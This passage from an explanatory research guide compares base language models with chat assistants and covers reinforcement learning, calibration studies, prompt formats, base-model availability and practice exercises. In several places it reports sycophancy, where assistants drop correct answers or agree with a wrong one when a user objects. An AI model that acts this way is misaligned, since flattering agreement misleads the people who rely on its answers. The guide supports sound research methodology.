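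Entirely new strategies seem harder to learn this way. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different approach from the one the model had practised. Outside help can make up for this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model received guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond its limit, and reinforcement learning then consolidated what it had learned. Its pass@1 and pass@256 both rose above the base model's. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

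The claim that reinforcement learning only selects solutions the base model can already produce describes many training runs well, but not all. Most of this research used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest developers can do far more training.

### Where experience with base models misleads

People used to base models often explain a reply by asking which web page it could have come from. That can show why a reply was possible, but not why an assistant gives it so often, because reward training can make a rare answer common. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, the earlier formula for reward training gives the right answer a final probability of 69%. What the developer rewarded may therefore be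 a better guide to an assistant's refusals or long chains of reasoning than what is common on the web.

The formula describes an ideal result, but in real training the model has to produce the right answer before that answer can be rewarded. An answer that rare would appear in a set of eight attempts less than 0.1% of the time. Developers can improve those odds by sampling more attempts, starting with easier problems or supplying examples. SFT failed to teach the sandwich metaphor with one copy but succeeded with five to seven.

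Post-training may therefore add a behaviour that the base model never shows. If a researcher draws 256 samples and the behaviour doesn't appear, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to that prompt and checkpoint, and the behaviour could still appear after training on another model's answers.

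## What should a researcher who has used only chat products do differently?

Experience with a chat product is a good basis for describing how that product behaves, but a much weaker one for explaining why or predicting how other models would behave.

### Three errors

The first error is to attribute a behaviour to post-training without testing the base model. The researcher makes this error because they see only the finished assistant, and post-training is the stage meant to shape its behaviour. People who know base models well can also attribute a behaviour to the wrong stage, as janus did with text-davinci-002.

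*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes a small comparison that shows why it helps to check the base model. When prompts asked the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B to introspect, "experience" appeared in 35% of its outputs and "philosophy" in 34%. The base model used "experience" in 15% of its outputs and "philosophy" in under 9%, a level the paper treats as noise. Post-training seems to have amplified the use of "experience" and may have added the use of "philosophy". A researcher who saw only the chat model's figures would probably attribute both entirely to post-training.

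The same can happen inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) behind agreement with a wrong answer in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then examined the same heads in the base model. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat version and 0.051 in the base model, so part of the mechanism existed before post-training. Post-training may have increased the effect by less than this difference, because heads chosen for being strongest in one model tend to look weaker in any other.

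Another error is to judge a base model by its reply to a bare instruction. Chat products nearly always attempt what they are told to do, so a researcher used to them can mistake a base model's poor reply for a lack of ability. The same objection applies to the Qwen3 comparison. The base model received each question after the words "Answer the following question", with no worked examples, so its measured rates may be too low. The paper acknowledges that a few-shot prompt would have been cleaner.

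The third error, generalising from one assistant to all language models, mostly comes from convenience. A researcher tests the one product they have access to and writes "language models" in the title. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant share a base model, but they reacted very differently when a user disagreed with them about the peanut story. Researchers who work with base models make a similar mistake when they generalise from those models to assistants.

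### Do base models and assistants differ only in degree?

According to *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), many studies of reasoning assume that base models and assistants both try to answer correctly, and that assistants are just better at it. The paper lists 23 studies that tested base models on reasoning, 12 of which tested no post-trained model. Some of these drew conclusions about language models in general.

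Chan and colleagues object to grading base models on correctness, because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is correct. They compare this to taking a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones and grading it on guessing the patient's sex. If it guessed worse for older patients, we could conclude little from that about a program trained to guess sex. Better training text doesn't remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, the researchers found a worked example of a common mistake about supply and demand. A base model could therefore answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong, but scoring software usually reads only the letter.

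Their experiment used pairs of prompts like these:

- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

"Sam made dinner" follows logically in the first case. "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow in the second, since Sam might have cooked anyway. But a model could produce both endings by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. The researchers gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models gave the ending this rule predicts on most prompts of both kinds.

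A wrong answer from a base model is weak evidence that it can't do the task. For example, a 545-byte program was enough to get good scores in school maths from Olmo 3 32B.

The experiment supports less than Chan and colleagues claim. They tested no assistants, so the experiment can't show that post-training changes the result. The second prompt also ends in "Therefore," when no new conclusion follows, and many people asked to finish the sentence would write the same fallacy. A few models didn't fit the pattern, mainly because they mixed up tenses or verbs, but the researchers count these exceptions as further support, so it's hard to say what result would have counted against their claim.

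To predict an answer key well, a base model has to get the answers right, and the probabilities base models assign to answers often closely match how often those answers are correct. Calling their correct answers "purely incidental" therefore goes too far. Assistants also don't always try to be correct, since many abandon a right answer when the user objects.

Chan and colleagues accept that developers now mix instructions into pretraining, but argue that pretraining, unlike post-training, doesn't deliberately leave out bad reasoning. This is less true than it was, because the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next discarded failed attempts before midtraining on the rest. So comparing the abilities of base models and chat assistants is reasonable as long as the prompt gives the base model good reason to continue with a correct answer. A single bare instruction doesn't do this.

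### Testing the claim that language models are overconfident

It is unclear which models the claim covers and which kind of confidence it refers to, so a researcher has to settle both before testing it. A reasonable procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down predictions. One might be that the base model's average likelihood will be within 5 points of its accuracy, and that the assistant's will be at least 10 points too high. Without a written prediction, it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards as an effect of post-training.
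2. Choose a matched pair, and confirm that the assistant was made from that exact base checkpoint. Since the claim is about language models in general, two or three pairs from different developers would be better.
3. Read the developer's report on pretraining. If midtraining included assistant answers, an overconfident base model may have learned its overconfidence from them.
4. Add checkpoints from between the stages of post-training where the developer has published them, as the Allen Institute for AI has for Tülu 3 and the OLMo models.
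5. Write several framings for the base model, such as a quiz with an answer key and an interview with an expert, and include worked examples. If the examples state a confidence, the figures should vary. A base model that sees "90%" three times will probably write it a fourth time.
6. Draw many samples of each answer at a temperature of 1, perhaps 20 to 50, and measure how often they agree.
7. Record the likelihoods of the answers as well as the confidence that the model states in words.

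The number of questions matters as much as the number of samples. For a behaviour with a true rate of p, measured on n independent prompts,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A rate near 50% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be about 40 to 60%. If two models each answer a different set of 100 prompts, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. Using 400 prompts per model halves both standard errors. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually helps too.

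Repeated samples can't replace more prompts. Fifty answers to each of 100 questions are not 5,000 independent tests, because if an assistant always gives the same answer to a question, the answers after the first add no new information.

Measuring calibration takes even more questions. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten confidence bins, each bin holds only ten, and a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an expected calibration error of around 10% by chance.

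The results would then support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Base model's likelihoods match its accuracy; assistant's are too high with and without its template | Post-training made this model overconfident |
| Assistant's likelihoods are too high only in its template | The chat format is needed to bring out the overconfidence |
| Both models' likelihoods are too high | Some of the cause comes before the base checkpoint |
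| Both models' likelihoods match their accuracy; assistant states figures that are too high | The claim is true of what the assistant writes but not of its likelihoods |
| The gap first appears between the SFT and DPO checkpoints | DPO or the data used for it is the likely cause |
| Different pairs give different results | The claim should name the models it applies to |
| Neither model is overconfident by any measure | The claim is false for these models and questions |

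The calibration studies make the first result the most likely one for multiple-choice questions.

In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues used much of this design on factual questions. They tested five matched pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The assistant made more of these errors than the base model in every pair. Giving assistants the base model's plain prompt reduced the number but left it well above the base model's. In Tülu 3, confident errors became more common after each training stage (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). When the researchers sampled new answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the assistants usually gave the same wrong answer.

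The exact figures are unreliable because the paper's tables contradict each other. In one table, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training. In another, covering the same two sets of questions, it rises by about 10 points on one set and 14 on the other. This is a serious flaw because judging overconfidence requires reliable accuracy figures. The direction of the result does agree with other work.

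The study also shows that two measures of confidence can mislead when a model answers in full sentences. A version of Mistral 7B after SFT wrote whole sentences where the base model wrote about three tokens. Measured by average token probability, it made almost no confident errors, because ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how certain the model was of the first token, but the first token of a sentence is often "The", which reveals little about the answer.

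Counting confident errors can also mislead. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers with at least 95% confidence and gets 4 wrong, while the assistant built from it gives 1,000 such answers and gets 40 wrong. The assistant has made ten times as many confident errors, but both models are right on 96% of their confident answers, so neither is overconfident on them.

### Can both models get an equivalent prompt?

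Researchers disagree about what a fair prompt is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base models and assistants identical text to complete. Because this could put assistants at a disadvantage, it then retested 21 of the assistants with questions in their own templates. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave assistants a direct question and base models a statement to complete.

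*LLM DNA* (2025), which describes a method for detecting related models, argues that leaving out the template is fairer. The method was 1 to 3% more accurate without templates, but this is weak support for the general claim. Plain text may make an assistant look more like its base model, which would help detect related models but could hide the differences a researcher wants to measure.

Using the chat template for both the base and chat models can also cause problems. *Steering grids* reports that Qwen3 1.7B's base model produced gibberish when prompts contained the chat markers. Other base models handle their templates well.

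No single prompt is fully equivalent for a base model and a chat assistant, so the best available approach is to vary the model and the format separately. Shapira and colleagues did this in their study of bargaining and other games, testing each base model and each assistant both in plain text and in the assistant's template. Comparing the two models in one format shows the effect of post-training, and comparing one model in both formats shows the effect of the template. They also excluded any pair in which either model assigned, on average, less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers. Other researchers could copy that check, because comparing answers is only meaningful when both models are answering the question.

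The prompt format may change the size of a result without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models' preferences between answers matched a reference ranking. The assistants matched it better than their base models at every size, both in plain text and in the chat template, but the template made the margin much larger for two of the assistants. A researcher who finds this pattern can have some confidence in which model scored higher, but should report the gap separately for each format.

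A researcher who writes ten framings for the base model and reports the best one should put the same effort into framings for the assistant. It is also safer to choose the best framing on one set of questions and measure the result on another.

### Which base models are available?

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of their frontier models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as having published the weights of less advanced models. But open weights don't always include a base model. For example, Qwen3 32B was released without one.

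Several recent base models are available in late 2026. Qwen has published a base version of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, though according to the newsletter Interconnects, only some sizes of Qwen3.5 came with base models. A user's copy of DeepSeek's page for its V4 models lists a base version of V4 Flash. That model has 284 billion parameters and, at about one byte per parameter, would need roughly 284 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

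The OLMo models and Arcee's three Trinity checkpoints are among the best options for comparing training stages. A newer option is K2 Horizon, a group of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) announced in September that it had released every model with weights, code, training data and methodology. The model page *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* says that intermediate checkpoints are already out for the 7-billion-parameter model, but *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* says that only the final checkpoint of the largest model is out, with the rest to follow. Before planning an experiment, a researcher should confirm that the checkpoint they need can be downloaded and comes from before SFT.

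Access programmes for academics mostly don't help with this. OpenAI offers 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models and tools (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). But the programme doesn't provide model weights or training data, which researchers who study AI itself have asked for (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

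Private access to base models may once have been easier to arrange, though the evidence here is informal recollection rather than documented policy. In *Model access for third parties*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4 by sending a message, and that most didn't want it because the assistant was so much more useful. Another commenter agrees, but says that any non-public model from a leading developer is now much harder to get.

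### Is this necessary for someone who studies only deployed assistants?

A researcher who has used only chat products arguably doesn't need to start working with base models. Someone who wants to know how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice needs the chatbot and a good set of questions, and a base model would add nothing. The public uses assistants, and the base models of the most popular ones are unavailable. Post-training can also add behaviours that the base model never showed. For research on reasoning, Chan and colleagues recommend putting post-trained models first.

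A researcher who only describes a chat product doesn't need to consider the base model, but most papers also offer a cause or a remedy, and then the base model matters. For example, a chatbot might give bad advice because its conversations resemble a forum where strangers give bad advice, in which case changing the format might help. But if the cause is that raters rewarded reassuring answers, the developer would need to change the training. Someone who has never used a base model may not think of the first explanation, even though they could test it on the product.

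Testing an open base model and its chat version, such as Olmo 3's, can show that an explanation is possible, or that a supposedly universal effect of post-training isn't universal. It doesn't establish that the explanation holds for a closed product like ChatGPT, which was trained differently. A few days of practice with base models is probably enough for someone who studies only products to learn which other explanations to test.

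### Five exercises

A small matched pair, such as the base and chat versions of Olmo 3 7B, is enough for all of these. The expected outcomes are predictions based on the evidence in earlier sections, and recent base models may behave more like assistants than older ones.

1. Give the base model "Why does the moon have phases?" 50 times on its own, then 50 times below one worked question and answer, and 50 times below three. Count how often it answers immediately. The first example should make a large difference and the next two much less.

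2. Write a short dialogue with labels for a user and an assistant, end it at the assistant's turn, and let the base model write 300 tokens. Then mark who is speaking in each line. The base model should answer and carry on with another message from the user, while the assistant in its own template should stop after one reply.

3. Ask both models for a digit, beginning the reply in a formal style, a careless one and a pirate's, with 100 samples of each. The base model's favourite digit should change with the style, or at least become clearly more or less common. The assistant should choose much the same digits every time, probably with a lot of sevens.

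4. Give the base model the two prompts about Ann and Sam. It should complete both, including the one where nothing follows. Then add worked examples from a logic textbook, some with valid conclusions and some where the answer is that nothing follows. If the base model now accepts the valid argument and rejects the invalid one, the bare prompt had hidden an ability. If it rejects both, it may only be copying the last example. Finally, ask the assistant in a chat whether each conclusion follows. It should usually get both right.

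5. Choose 50 easy trivia questions and 50 hard ones. Ask both models for an answer and a percentage confidence, and separately draw 20 answers to each question. The stated percentages should differ little between easy and hard questions. Agreement among the base model's answers should fall sharply on the hard ones, and agreement among the assistant's should fall less.
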